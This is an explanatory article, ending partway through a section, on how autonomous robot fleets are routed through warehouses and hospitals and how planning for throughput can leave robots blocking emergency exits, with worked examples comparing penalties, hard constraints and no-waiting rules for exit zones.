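# Throughput against Safety in Autonomous Robot Fleets: Blocked Exits, Fleet Stops and Evacuation Routes

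## How robot fleets are directed and what an emergency demands of them

A robot fleet is a group of mobile robots that work in one place under common control. Fleets carry shelves and parcels through warehouses, meals and linen through hospitals, and books through libraries. Fleets of driverless taxis carry passengers through cities. A central program, the fleet manager, usually assigns tasks, plans routes and controls traffic. Its usual aim is high throughput, measured as the number of tasks the fleet completes per hour. The robots share their floors with people, who have to get out in a fire. A plan that is good for throughput can leave a robot in front of an emergency exit, and stopping every robot when the alarm sounds can keep it there.

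Amazon runs the largest fleet. In 2025 it announced its one millionth robot, across more than 300 facilities, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still puts the number at more than one million. Not all of these machines drive around, since the count includes robot arms and large pallet-sorting machines, according to Capital's *Amazon a depășit un milion de roboți în depozite*. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025), which describes machine-learning models trained on the fleet's movements, reports hundreds of thousands of robots on the company's storage and sorting floors. Worldwide, manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and transport and logistics took the largest share, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*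 (2026).

For blocked exits, the number of robots in one building matters more than the number worldwide. *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (Petković, Hvězda and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 50 to 800 for a robotized warehouse. Robot maker MiR's commercial fleet-management software handles up to 100, according to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024). Amazon Robotics describes thousands of robots in warehouse settings.

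### From an order to a moving robot

Suppose a customer orders three products. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Real Robot Dynamics and Interdependent Tasks* (Lehoux-Lebacque, Silander and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system from the research company NAVER LABS would handle the order. The software first assigns the tasks. It takes orders in the sequence they arrive, and assigns each order to the workstation that will be free soonest and each product to the robot that will be free soonest. At this stage it uses ideal travel times, which assume that robots never get in each other's way.

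The route planner, the part of the fleet manager that sets which robot occupies which place at which time, must then account for the other robots. In the NAVER LABS system, it plans one robot's trip at a time. Each new trip takes the quickest route that avoids all the trips already planned, which the program treats as moving obstacles. The planner also reserves a way back to a waiting place, where the robot can stand idle without blocking the others. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues prove that if every robot has such a place and starts from it, their method always finds a workable plan. The software repeats the planning at regular intervals as new orders come in.

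Traffic control sends the robots their routes and adjusts them when one runs late. One common interface for this is VDA 5050, which the German car industry association VDA developed with the machinery makers' association VDMA to connect vehicles of different makes to the same control system (VDA, 2022). Under VDA 5050, a robot receives a fixed stretch of path, the "base", and a provisional continuation, the "horizon". The central software can change the horizon at any time but not the base, because nothing guarantees that the correction would reach the robot, as a contributor to the Open Robotics forum explains in the thread *Vda5050*. A new route therefore takes effect only from the end of the released base.

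The robot navigates by itself between the points on its route. It estimates its position by matching laser and camera readings against a map, and it steers around obstacles such as a pallet left in the aisle. Version 3.0.0 of the interface, which VDA (2026) issued in March 2026, lets a robot plan its own detailed path between waypoints and share that path with the central control. It still supports predefined trajectories for robots that depend on them. The central control can also mark out zones, and The Robot Report lists restricted areas, one-way routes and areas that a robot may enter only with explicit authorization.

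The last part is the safety system on the robot itself. If a person comes too close, a laser scanner triggers a stop, regardless of the planned route. Keith and La describe one scanner with a field of 270 degrees and a response time of 67 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, the highest speed they list for current robots, a robot travels about 13 centimetres before it begins to brake. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues write that a heavy robot at full speed can take many seconds and several metres to stop. To avoid abrupt stops, the system that Petković and colleagues simulated also slows robots in a wider area around a person.

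These parts work from different information. Task assignment, route planning and traffic control have the position and planned path of every robot, but no record of the people on the floor unless someone has installed a system to track them. Navigation and the safety scanner cover one robot and its surroundings. The scanner can detect a person a few metres away, but it has no information about whether a fire alarm has gone off or whether the robot behind is about to block the only way back. The fleet manager can have both facts, but it needs a working network to act on them.

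### Multi-agent path finding

The route planner must find routes for many robots on one map so that no two collide, a task researchers call multi-agent path finding (MAPF). *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the classical form, in which the map is a graph of places (vertices) joined by links (edges). Time runs in equal steps, and in each step a robot either waits at its vertex or moves to a neighbouring one. Let a(t) and b(t) be the places of robots a and b after t steps. Their plans have a vertex collision if both robots are in the same place at the same time, so that a(t) = b(t) for some t. They have an edge collision if the robots drive through each other as they swap places, so that a(t+1) = b(t) and b(t+1) = a(t) for some t. Stern and colleagues call this a swapping conflict, while more recent work such as *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent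 Path Planning* (2026) calls it an edge conflict.

A grid of nine cells can show both vertex and edge collisions. Cells A1, B1 and C1 lie along a wall, with A2, B2 and C2 in the row behind them and A3, B3 and C3 in the row behind that. Robot a has to go from A1 to C1, and robot b from C1 to A1. If both set off along the wall, they meet in B1 after one step, which is a vertex collision. If b waits one step first, a reaches B1 while b is still in C1, and on the next step they try to swap cells, which is an edge collision. The robots can avoid both collisions if b goes around through C2, B2 and A2 while a drives straight along the wall. Robot a then needs 2 steps and robot b needs 4.

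Planners compare such solutions by a single number. The sum of costs is the total travel time of all robots, here 2 + 4 = 6. The makespan is the time until the last robot arrives, here 4. The two measures can rank plans differently. If robot a drives to B1, waits there for two extra steps and then goes on to C1, the makespan is still 4 because robot b takes that long anyway, but the sum of costs rises to 8. Minimizing only the makespan therefore doesn't favor the plan in which robot a keeps moving.

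In a working warehouse, a robot that reaches its target gets another one, so there is no last arrival. Stern and colleagues call this online MAPF, though it is often called lifelong MAPF in other papers. Throughput is the natural measure here, but a planner may pursue it indirectly. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues aim to maximize throughput over the stream of orders, and they do so by minimizing the makespan of the currently known orders in each planning round.

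Finding the best plan is NP-hard even on a simple grid, so nobody has a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Fleet managers instead use good plans that they can compute quickly. The grid also leaves out the room real robots need to turn, the time they need to brake, and the fact that a large robot can cover several vertices at once. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues found that plans made under the simpler assumptions quickly led to collisions when realistic robots carried them out.

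### Stopping and clearing

In an emergency, a fleet may have to stop any robot that is endangering someone and keep its robots out of the way of people leaving the building.

A robot's onboard scanner halts only that robot, while an emergency stop, which a person triggers and which overrides whatever else the machines are doing, can halt many. When all the robots stop where they stand, the result is a freeze. Clearance means moving robots out of exits and escape routes after an alarm, before they stop. Brian Gerkey, then head of the non-profit developer Open Robotics, asked for clearance in Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, saying that in a fire alarm "we need robots to go to the sides of hallways". He thought developers had to build this in, even though he expected it to be needed very rarely. Some commercial products now advertise such a function.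 SAP's *Control, monitor and optimize your AGVs, AMRs, forklifts and tugger trains* lists evacuations among its fleet manager's jobs, along with traffic and battery management.

A single robot in a doorway can bring the two demands into conflict. Suppose a robot 70 centimetres wide is passing through a doorway 1 metre wide. If a worker trips in front of it, the robot should stop at once, and the 30-centimetre gap beside it hardly matters. But if the fire alarm sounds while the robot is in the doorway and forty people are heading there, a stopped robot leaves a gap that most of them cannot get through. The scanner makes this worse, because it keeps the robot stopped whenever it detects another person coming up to the door. If an engineer has programmed the robot to ignore the scanner during an alarm, it can drive out, but it will then be moving close to people and may weigh a tonne with its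 load.

The robot can avoid part of the conflict by driving out of the doorway in the seconds before the first people arrive, and then stopping. To do this, it must receive the alarm promptly and have a clear path to a place where it can stop.

Petković and colleagues' planner for warehouse workers makes a similar choice between stopping robots and moving them. When a worker needs a route, the software stops all the robots and looks for a path around them. If it finds none, it plans the path as if the floor were empty and sends the robots to places clear of it. In simulation, the complete system, which also predicts where a straying worker is heading, cut encounters between people and robots by 91% and raised total deliveries by 28% compared with other methods. This is decent evidence that a fleet can make way for people and still get its work done, but weaker evidence about evacuation, because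 the simulation involved only a few workers with navigation devices and the planner could wait for the robots to stop before it began.

Whether a central system can clear a doorway also depends on which commands the robots accept. Open-RMF, the open-source software that Gerkey was describing, coordinates fleets from several makers and was first used in Singapore hospitals. Some makers share only their robots' locations with it. Others also share the robots' planned paths, or accept commands to pause and resume, and the more open ones let the central software send a robot to a given point. If a fleet accepts only pause and resume, the central system can stop the robots but can't direct them out of a doorway.

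### Exit zones and the rules that protect them

The law generally requires building operators to keep emergency exits usable. For a route planner to follow this rule, the places it affects must be marked on the map. An exit zone is the floor area that must stay free so people can reach and use an emergency exit. A large robot covers more than one vertex, so it can extend into an exit zone even when the point marking its position is outside. A refuge bay is a marked place where a robot can stand without narrowing any escape route. The waiting places in the NAVER LABS system are similar, but they only have to keep a robot clear of other robots' routes. A good waiting place could therefore be in a dead end beside a fire door, where a robot might obstruct people trying to leave.

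A planner can protect an exit zone with a hard constraint or a soft penalty. A hard constraint rules out any plan that breaks the zone's rules, whatever the plan would gain, just as multi-agent path finding (MAPF) rules out collisions. A soft penalty only lowers the plan's score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

On the nine-cell grid, the difference is a few steps. Suppose there is an emergency exit in the wall at B1, and B1 is the exit zone. The best plan so far, with a sum of costs of 6, sends robot a straight through the zone. Under a hard constraint, the planner must discard that plan. Both robots then need the middle row, and one has to move into the bottom row to let the other pass, so one trip takes 4 steps and the other 6, for a total of 10.

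Under a soft penalty, the planner's choice of route depends on the size of the penalty. If each time step in B1 adds a penalty of 3, the route past the exit totals 6 + 3 = 9, less than the detour's 10, so robot a drives through the exit zone. With a penalty of 5, the same route totals 11, and the planner takes the detour. If a queue in the bottom row then adds two steps to the detour, its total rises to 12, and the planner returns to the route past the exit even though the penalty is unchanged.

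Commercial systems offer both kinds of rule. Zones in the newest version of VDA 5050 can block an area or lower its priority, according to *VDA 5050 Explained*, a guide from BlueBotics, which makes navigation systems. BlueBotics warns buyers that some robots cannot work with zones and that others can use only certain types. An operator with a mixed fleet may therefore block an exit zone on the map and still need another way to keep some robots out of it.

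## How planning for throughput puts robots in front of exits

Robots end up in front of emergency exits for four reasons. The exit may be missing from the route planner's map. It may be on the map but protected only by a soft penalty, which a time saving can outweigh. The rule protecting the exit may cover robots that drive through the exit zone but not robots that wait, queue or break down there, or the loads they drop. Or a robot may be instructed to clear the way in an emergency but be unable to do so until it has finished a task.

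When an exit is missing from the map, the planner treats the space in front of it as ordinary floor and never compares the exit's safety value with throughput. The optimizer trades a clear exit for time only when blocking the exit carries a soft penalty. Increasing that penalty has no effect on an exit until someone adds it to the map, and even a better map won't prevent a robot from blocking an exit when its battery runs out.

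### Exits missing from the map

Suppose a warehouse has a long, narrow aisle with a fire door at the far end, and two robots can pass each other only at the wider spot in front of the door. If the map shows that spot as free floor, the planner will use it as a passing place, and one robot will stand there each time another comes the other way. This mapping mistake is easy to make because a closed door flush with the wall can look much like the wall in a robot's laser scan. Someone has to mark the exit by hand, and mark it again if builders move the door.

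Research on warehouse layouts leaves exits out too. In *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) used a program to rearrange the shelves to raise throughput. Most warehouses arrange shelves in rectangular blocks, a pattern that dates from when people fetched the goods. The researchers dropped this pattern because it helps people find things but hardly matters to robots.

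Their program starts from random layouts and changes a few squares of floor at a time. An optimization routine then repairs each new layout to meet a set of rules, making as few changes as possible. A simulator runs a fleet on the repaired layout five times. The program keeps the layout if its average throughput beats that of earlier ones with a similar number of shelf groups and a similar trip length. Since testing one layout can take ten minutes, the researchers also trained a neural network to predict the results and pick out promising layouts.

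On a grid of 36 by 33 squares with 240 shelves, all ten test runs with 200 robots on the conventional layout ended in congestion, which the researchers define as more than half the robots waiting in the same time step. None of the ten runs on the best new layout ended in congestion. The number of robots the floor could support rose from fewer than 150 to more than 300.

A valid layout must let robots get from any starting point or destination to any other, put every pick-up point next to a shelf, and give every shelf at least two pick-up points, with the number of shelves fixed. None of these constraints covers exits or evacuation, and the reported results cover throughput, congestion and computing time but not how far a person would have to walk to a door.

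More recent work has made the search much faster but still doesn't account for exits. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulations with a calculation. The program works out the share of trips that would cross each cell of the floor if every robot took a shortest route. It then moves shelves one at a time to reduce the load on the busiest cell while keeping trips short.

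This works because the busiest cell limits the throughput of the whole fleet. Let ℓ* be the share of trips that cross that cell, and c the largest number of robots that can enter one cell per time step. If the fleet completes λ trips per time step, then λℓ* robots enter the busiest cell in each step, so λ cannot exceed c/ℓ*. In the conventional layout, ℓ* is 0.139. The researchers measured c at 0.73 in simulation, which limits throughput to about 5.2 trips per time step. Rearranging the shelves lowers ℓ* to about 0.06 and raises the limit to about 12.

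In simulation, the number of robots the warehouse could sustain rose from about 175 to between 300 and 350. The search took 19 minutes on one processor core, compared with about 25 hours on a 64-core machine for earlier methods. A layout counts as valid if all the open floor is connected and every shelf has an open cell beside it. This gives people a little protection, because a person can walk from any open cell to any other once the robots are out of the way, but it doesn't limit how far they may have to walk.

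Spreading the traffic can also make a quiet exit busier. The shares for all cells add up to the average number of cells on a trip, so lowering the peak moves traffic elsewhere unless trips get shorter. The calculation counts this as the same improvement whether it takes traffic away from a fire door, which makes people safer, or sends it past one, which puts them at more risk. Luo and colleagues' program already rejects any shelf move that would cut off part of the floor, so it could also check exits at that step.

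Leaving out exits is a reasonable simplification for comparing algorithms, and it doesn't show that any real warehouse has a blocked door. An architect or fire inspector may correct the layout before anyone builds it. Keith and La describe one study of such irregular layouts as assuming a fully automated warehouse with no human staff. But the grids in both layout studies include workstations, and in the 2023 study these are explicitly where robots meet human workers. Those workers need exits, as does anyone who goes onto the floor to repair a robot.

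### Penalties that a time saving outweighs

A planner can put robots in front of an emergency exit to save time. In an invented example, forty robots repeat the same trip all day. The direct route passes an exit and takes 240 seconds, while a detour that avoids the exit takes 252 seconds. On the direct route, each robot makes 15 trips an hour, so the fleet makes 600. On the detour, the fleet makes about 571, or 4.8% fewer.

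The operator leaves both routes open and adds a penalty of *p* seconds for crossing the exit zone. Congestion adds *d* seconds to the detour. The planner compares 240 + *p* seconds for the route past the exit with 252 + *d* seconds for the detour, and sends a robot past the exit when 12 + *d* exceeds *p*. A penalty below 12 seconds would not keep robots out of the exit zone even on an empty floor. With a penalty of 20 seconds, robots start crossing the zone once the delay on the detour exceeds 8 seconds.

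| Delay on the detour | Trip time by the detour | Trips per hour if all robots take the detour | Planner's choice with a 20-second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 252 s | 571 | Detour |
| 8 s | 260 s | 554 | Either route |
| 20 s | 272 s | 529 | Past the exit |
| 60 s | 312 s | 462 | Past the exit |

The rule therefore fails when the floor is busiest. Each robot that goes past the exit leaves the detour a little less crowded. If the planner has up-to-date travel times, the delay on the detour will settle at about 8 seconds, and the excess traffic will run through the exit zone.

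The penalty exists only in the planner's calculation. A robot that crosses the exit zone still finishes its trip in 240 seconds, so the fleet's measured throughput goes up when robots cross the zone despite the penalty. An engineer who adjusts the penalty to get the most trips per hour will tend to set it too low to protect the exit.

A larger penalty, such as 100 seconds, would keep robots on the detour until the delay exceeded 88 seconds. But a traffic jam can cause a delay of any length and can develop suddenly as a fleet grows. In one set of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the conventional layout handled a median of 5.4 trips per time step with 175 robots. With 200 robots, eight of ten runs ended below 1 trip per time step. A penalty that worked well in tests with 175 robots could fail after the operator added 25 more.

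Researchers have automated the tuning of such costs. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) introduced the guidance graph, a copy of the warehouse map that gives every move and every wait its own cost. A program simulates the fleet with different costs, within set limits, and searches for those that give the highest throughput. If an engineer raises the cost of crossing an exit zone but leaves that cost adjustable, the program can lower it again.

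A later version recalculates the penalties from traffic patterns. *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) reports that this improved throughput for two planning algorithms on four maps. In the forty-robot warehouse, such a program could change the penalty as well as respond to the delay. It might lower the penalty on the exit route just as the detour filled up, unless the operator had fixed that penalty beforehand.

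Researchers in this field know the limits of costs, though they have studied them for a different reason. Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs*, write that a high cost "only discourages agents from using" a link between two places. To stop robots from meeting head-on in an aisle, they let the program make links one-way, a hard constraint, as well as adjust the links' costs.

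On their warehouse map, the method that chose directions and costs together gave the highest throughput with both planning algorithms they tested, though no method was best on every map. The program must keep costs within limits and every place on the map reachable from every other. Neither constraint refers to exits, and the second even prevents the program from closing an exit zone. The program can make traffic past the door one-way, but robots must still be able to reach every cell. To keep robots out altogether, an engineer would have to remove the zone from the map before the program starts.

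Less congestion can still make an exit safer. If better traffic rules cut the delay on the detour from 20 seconds to 5, the 20-second penalty is again large enough to keep the robots away from the door. This lasts only while the operator keeps the fleet at the same size. The studies present running more robots on the same floor as a main benefit, but adding those robots may bring the delay back.

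### Waiting, queues, breakdowns and dropped loads

A rule can discourage robots from driving through an exit zone and still let one stand there. Suppose the 20-second penalty applies when a robot drives into the zone. A robot that enters and waits three minutes for a workstation incurs the same single penalty as one that crosses in three seconds. Some published methods set a separate cost for waiting at each place, as *Guidance Graph Optimization* does, but an earlier scheme in its comparison, from 2023, varies the cost of driving and fixes the cost of waiting at 1.

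Queues are a likely way for robots to end up in front of exits. In the warehouse system that Petković and colleagues simulated, a loaded robot drives to the start of the queue for a picking station and then moves up through it. The length of the queue depends on how fast the people at the station work. If the lane has room for five robots and there is a fire door behind it, the sixth robot stands in front of the door. This can happen even if no planned route ends at the exit, and a check of routes on a quiet morning wouldn't find the problem.

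The planner can hold robots back instead. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues suggest avoiding congestion at the workstations by limiting how many robots work on one order, and their system sends a robot to its waiting place if the station isn't ready. This keeps the queue short, but it helps keep exits clear only if the waiting places are away from them.

For throughput, the best place for an idle robot to wait is close to its next job and out of the way of other robots, which in a hospital may be an alcove off a busy corridor. Nanci Timmins, a chief fire and life safety officer for hospital buildings in California, lists obstruction of escape routes among the concerns about automated carts. The conditions for approval in Timmins (2023), *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, prohibit carts from parking in exit corridors or corridor alcoves.

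Another condition covers carts that stop because of the alarm. When it sounds, fire doors across a corridor close automatically, and a cart on its way through has to stop in front of them. The hospital must keep a clear area at the approach to the closed doors, at least as wide as the corridor's required minimum. A planner that checked only the cart's original route would have found no problem, because the doors were open when the cart set off.

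Even if operators allow robots to cross an exit zone but not stop in it, a robot can still stop there if its battery dies, a wheel fails or its safety scanner detects someone walking up to the door. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends a contingency plan that accounts for the risk of robots failing or stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first aid equipment.

Software can strand a robot as well. In Petković and colleagues' system, when the planner finds no route for a robot, the robot goes into a "failed" state and the system tries again every few seconds. If the robot is in an exit zone and the aisle ahead is jammed, it may stay there until the jam clears.

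A dropped load is harder to detect because the fleet manager tracks robots, not cartons. Petković and colleagues list fallen goods, along with robot malfunctions, among the problems that need a person's attention. If a carton falls in front of a fire door and the robot drives on, the fleet manager's map may show the exit zone as empty. Other robots may detect the carton as an obstacle and steer around it, so deliveries continue even though the exit is partly blocked. A hard constraint on the robots' positions doesn't cover fallen loads.

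### Emergency behaviour that waits for a task

A robot can be late to clear an exit route if its software treats the alarm as the next job, even if it has a correct map, a strict rule against parking, and a program for clearing the way. Suppose a hospital robot has 90 seconds left on a linen delivery when the alarm sounds, and its route runs through an exit zone. If the instruction to clear the corridor goes to the end of its task list, the robot will spend those 90 seconds finishing the delivery, possibly moving against the flow of people leaving.

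Engineers can have good reasons for not interrupting a task immediately. A robot that is halfway through lifting a shelf may need a few seconds to finish the lift or lower the shelf before it can drive safely. Problems arise when the software also prevents interruptions during the rest of the delivery, which has little to do with the lift. Traffic control can add to the delay if it has already released a stretch of path that it can't take back.

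Some commercial products interrupt the task instead. MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises a module that sends robots out of predefined zones as soon as it receives a fire alarm signal. The robots can resume or recover the interrupted missions afterwards. This is the maker's description, not a test result, but it suggests that a fleet can respond to an alarm immediately without abandoning its work.

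Connecting the building's alarm to the robots is a separate step. Omron's *Five considerations for mobile robot safety* warns that robots may still be operating while people are trying to leave, and advises operators to make this connection so that the robots get out of the way. Collision avoidance alone won't make them move aside. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues that robots in an evacuation should take up as little of people's space as possible and avoid impeding their movement. A robot waiting in a doorway for its next instruction may never touch anyone but still take up space people need and impede their movement.

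A related problem occurred in Chandler, Arizona, in June 2026. VICE's *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* reports that the robot drove into a police operation while officers repeatedly ordered it to turn around. It stayed there even after police set off a flashbang, and a technician eventually took it away in a truck. DoorDash said the robot had stopped and waited as designed, and VICE writes that it didn't directly interfere with the operation.

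The two parts of this account suggest different faults. If the robot kept driving because it had an order to deliver, the delivery took priority over the emergency. If it stood still because it was programmed to stop when it met something unexpected, its emergency behaviour left it in the way. The report doesn't establish how much each fault contributed. No emergency exit was involved, but either fault could leave a robot stuck in a corridor. Driverless taxis have also stopped in the path of emergency crews.

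### How often an exit is blocked

The chance that a freeze leaves a robot in an exit zone depends on how much of the time the zone is occupied. In the forty-robot warehouse, suppose the zone is 2 metres long and each robot is 1 metre long and drives through at 1 metre per second. Some part of the robot is then in the zone for 3 seconds. If all 600 trips an hour pass through and no two robots are there at once, the zone is occupied for 1,800 seconds of each hour, or half the time. If only a tenth of the trips pass through, it is occupied 5% of the time.

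An emergency stop can freeze a robot at any point in its trip. MMH's *Warehouse Safety* describes a site where opening the door to a caged area automatically sends an emergency stop to every robot. If the stop comes at a random moment, the chance that it leaves a robot in a given exit zone equals the share of time that robots occupy that zone. In a building with four exit zones, each occupied 5% of the time and independently of the others, the chance that a stop leaves a robot in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

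Robots are unlikely to occupy the exit zones of a real building independently, because a busy period affects the whole floor. If they always occupied all four zones at the same moments, the chance of a freeze blocking at least one exit would be only 5%, but any freeze that blocked one would block all four. If they never occupied two zones at the same time, the chance would be 20%. In all of these cases, a freeze blocks 0.2 exits on average.

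The 5% is also an average over the day. At 60 crossings an hour, an eight-hour shift has 480. With a soft penalty, most of these will happen when the detour is congested. If they all fall within two busy hours, each exit zone is occupied 20% of the time during those hours. A freeze during those hours would then have about a 59% chance of leaving a robot in at least one of the four exit zones, again assuming independence. Freezes may also be more likely at such times, for example if a worker opens the cage door to clear a jam.

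Stopped robots can obstruct an exit more than passing ones. A robot that breaks down in an exit zone for 20 minutes occupies it for as long as 400 crossings would. One such breakdown in an eight-hour shift would raise the time the zone is occupied from 5% to about 9% of the shift. An operator who counted only planned crossings would miss almost half of that occupied time.

More robots on the same floor increase the exposure further. The smaller warehouse that Luo and colleagues studied has 948 open cells. An average open cell holds a robot about 18% of the time with 175 robots and about 32% of the time with 300. Cells near an exit may be occupied more or less often than the average. Still, if an operator used a better layout to run 300 robots instead of 175, many more would be standing in people's way after a freeze, even if no route had moved closer to a door.

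In all these figures, any robot in the zone counts as a blockage, although a small robot beside a wide door may leave enough room to pass. The figures also depend on invented traffic. There appear to be no public field measurements of how often fleet robots block emergency exits. MiR's advice and Timmins's conditions are evidence that a manufacturer and a hospital building official take the hazard seriously, but neither includes a rate, and the Arizona case is a single incident on a street.

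Operators could measure much of the obstruction at exits with data they already have. The fleet manager tracks the robots' positions, so operators who mark the exit zones on the map can calculate how long robots spend in each zone every hour, and distinguish robots that are crossing from those that are queuing or broken down. Detecting dropped loads would still require a camera or a person walking the floor.

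## Writing clear exits into the route planner

An engineer can choose among five rules for keeping exits clear. The route planner can add a penalty for using an exit zone, or it can put clear exits ahead of throughput whatever the loss. The engineer can remove exit zones from the map, or let robots cross them but not stop there. The most demanding rule covers the whole fleet and allows the planner to use only arrangements from which all the robots can reach a refuge bay within a set time.

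### Where a rule enters the search

Many planners find a robot's route by searching through pairs of place and time. From "cell B1 at step 3", the search can continue to a neighbouring cell at step 4, or to B1 at step 4 if the robot waits. The planner first extends the partial route with the lowest total of time used so far and estimated time still needed.

Other robots appear in this search as forbidden pairs. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, describe a standard method called Conflict-Based Search, which starts by finding each robot's shortest route, ignoring collisions. It then picks a collision, say robots a and b both in B1 at step 1, and splits the problem into two branches. One branch bars a from B1 at step 1, and the other bars b. The program replans the barred robot's route in each branch and repeats the process until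 it finds a set of routes without collisions. Prioritized planning, which the NAVER LABS system uses, plans one robot at a time and is quicker.

When a planner searches for routes step by step, an exit rule can change the weight of a step, remove some steps, or reject certain combinations of robot positions. Planners trained on data may not search this way, and they need a different kind of constraint.

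### Penalties and strict priority

A soft penalty discourages steps into the exit zone without forbidding them, so it never leaves the planner without a plan. But it doesn't guarantee that the exit stays clear. In the forty-robot warehouse, a delay on the detour could outweigh the penalty, and the planner would then send a robot through the exit zone.

Strict priority works without a penalty. The search keeps two totals for each plan, the steps robots spend in exit zones and the travel time. It compares exit steps first and uses travel time only to break ties. On the nine-cell grid with an exit at B1, the straight route has 1 exit step and a total travel time of 6, while the detour has 0 exit steps and a total travel time of 10. The planner takes the detour, and would do so even if a queue raised the detour's travel time to 100.

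This minimizes the use of exit zones if the search finds the best plan for all the robots together, which fast planners don't guarantee. A prioritized planner, for example, could park the first robot on the only detour and leave the next one no route except past the door.

Even the lowest possible use of exit zones may be high. If the only way to a packing station runs past a fire door, every trip to the station needs exit steps that the priority can't prevent. The rule can also cause long delays for little benefit, since the planner would make robots queue for ten minutes to spare an exit zone one second of traffic.

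### Taking exit zones off the map

The engineer can instead delete the exit zone's cells, and the links to them, from the map. Conflict-Based Search already bars one robot from one cell at one step, and deletion extends that ban to every robot at every step. Nearly any planner can therefore apply it without a new method, and has fewer cells to search.

For a large robot, the engineer must also delete nearby places where its body would extend into the exit zone. The NAVER LABS planner allows a more exact solution because it compares the floor area each robot covers with a table of reserved areas and times. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues note that the table could also hold moving obstacles other than robots. An engineer could enter an exit zone as an obstacle that never moves.

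Deletion guarantees that no planned route enters the exit zone. On the nine-cell grid this adds four steps. On another map the effect could be much worse, because deleting an exit zone that fills the only aisle to a group of shelves cuts those shelves off. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they made links one-way. Their program always keeps a link open in both directions if it is a "bridge", meaning that removing it would split the map. A program can find all the bridges in a single pass over the map, and a similar pass finds the cells whose removal would split it. An engineer can therefore check a proposed exit zone before deleting it.

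Deleting exit zones from a map can also jam the robots even if the map stays connected. Suppose robots circulate on a ring of twelve cells, one of which is an exit zone. If they all drive clockwise, each can reach any cell. Deleting the exit zone leaves a line of eleven cells. Two robots can't pass each other on a line, so no plan exists if each has to reach a cell beyond the other.

A planner can lose a proven guarantee in this way. *Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) proves that its planner, PUSH, brings every robot to its goal in a finite number of steps. The proof requires that the robots that have been travelling longest go first and that the map is biconnected, which means roughly that removing any single point doesn't split it. The ring is biconnected, but the line isn't. The proof also assumes that robots spend no time on tasks at their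 goals, so it wouldn't cover a warehouse where they stop to lift shelves.

Deletion also protects an exit only while the map is up to date. In the forum thread *[Nav2] Request for Comment*, a developer with Open-RMF experience asked for lanes that operators can close and reopen while the robots are running, for example around maintenance work, and that close automatically when an obstacle occupies them. Operator-controlled closures would let an operator protect a temporary exit within minutes. But every closure can cut the map or turn a ring into a line, so the software would have to repeat the check each time.

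### Crossing without waiting

Where the only aisle runs past an exit, the engineer can let robots cross the exit zone but not wait there. This protects the exit less than deleting the zone from the map, but it keeps the map connected. The search drops the move from "B1 at step 3" to "B1 at step 4" and keeps the moves to other cells.

On the nine-cell grid, robot a can still drive straight past the exit, for a total travel time of 6. The rule eliminates the plan in which robot a pauses in B1 for two extra steps, which a planner that minimizes only the makespan could otherwise choose.

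In a guidance graph, the map with adjustable weights, a link from a place to itself represents waiting. An engineer could delete these links in the exit zone, but would have to change Zhang and colleagues' definition, which includes one at every place. In their model, these links also represent turning on the spot, so without them robots couldn't cross an exit zone where the aisle bends.

If the zone has two or more cells, a ban on waiting isn't enough, because a robot could shuttle between two of them until the way ahead is free. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues saw such needless movement in their simulations. A search that ranks routes only by arrival time doesn't favor standing still over moving, so they added a preference for less movement. In an exit zone, the planner could count the steps since the robot entered and discard any route where that count exceeds a limit. The search must then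 distinguish a robot that has just entered a cell from one that has been in the zone for two steps. This adds little computation if exit zones are a small part of the floor.

Planners that look only a short way ahead should also check that a whole crossing, up to a free place on the far side, fits in the planning window before accepting it. Li and colleagues' planner, RHCR, prevents collisions only within a window of the next few steps and plans again before the window ends. A robot could be in the exit zone at the end of the window with a stationary robot just ahead, and it may then have no permitted move in the next round. Traffic control has to follow the same principle, because under VDA 5050 a robot whose released base ends in the exit zone will stop there.

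Li and colleagues show how a short window can hold robots in place indefinitely. In their example, two robots face each other in a corridor and the window is two steps long. The best-scoring plan has both robots wait for two steps and then drive through each other, which the planner allows because the collision lies outside the window. Two steps later, the planner finds the same plan again. To fix this, they lengthen the window until at least a chosen number of robots make progress.

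Delays can also make a robot stop in an exit zone it was only meant to cross, since the robot ahead may not leave on time. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues simulated robots that took up to 10% longer than planned on each stretch. With four robots, the plans led to a collision after a median of 2 minutes. When the researchers reserved each place for an extra 4 seconds before and after the planned time, the median rose to 6 minutes. The median time to finish all the tasks stayed at 15 minutes, but the median planning time rose from 137 to 592 seconds. For a small fleet, then, adding margins around an exit crossing would mainly increase computing time. None of this helps if a robot breaks down in the zone or a freeze stops it there.

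### Layouts in which every task can finish

Hard constraints can leave robots without a route, so it helps to know which layouts always provide one. In *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures*, Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner (2015) studied a factory where workers can send a robot from one workplace to another at any time. Robots start, finish and rest at places called endpoints. They call a layout valid if a robot resting at one endpoint can never cut off the route between two others. Later papers call such a layout a well-formed infrastructure.

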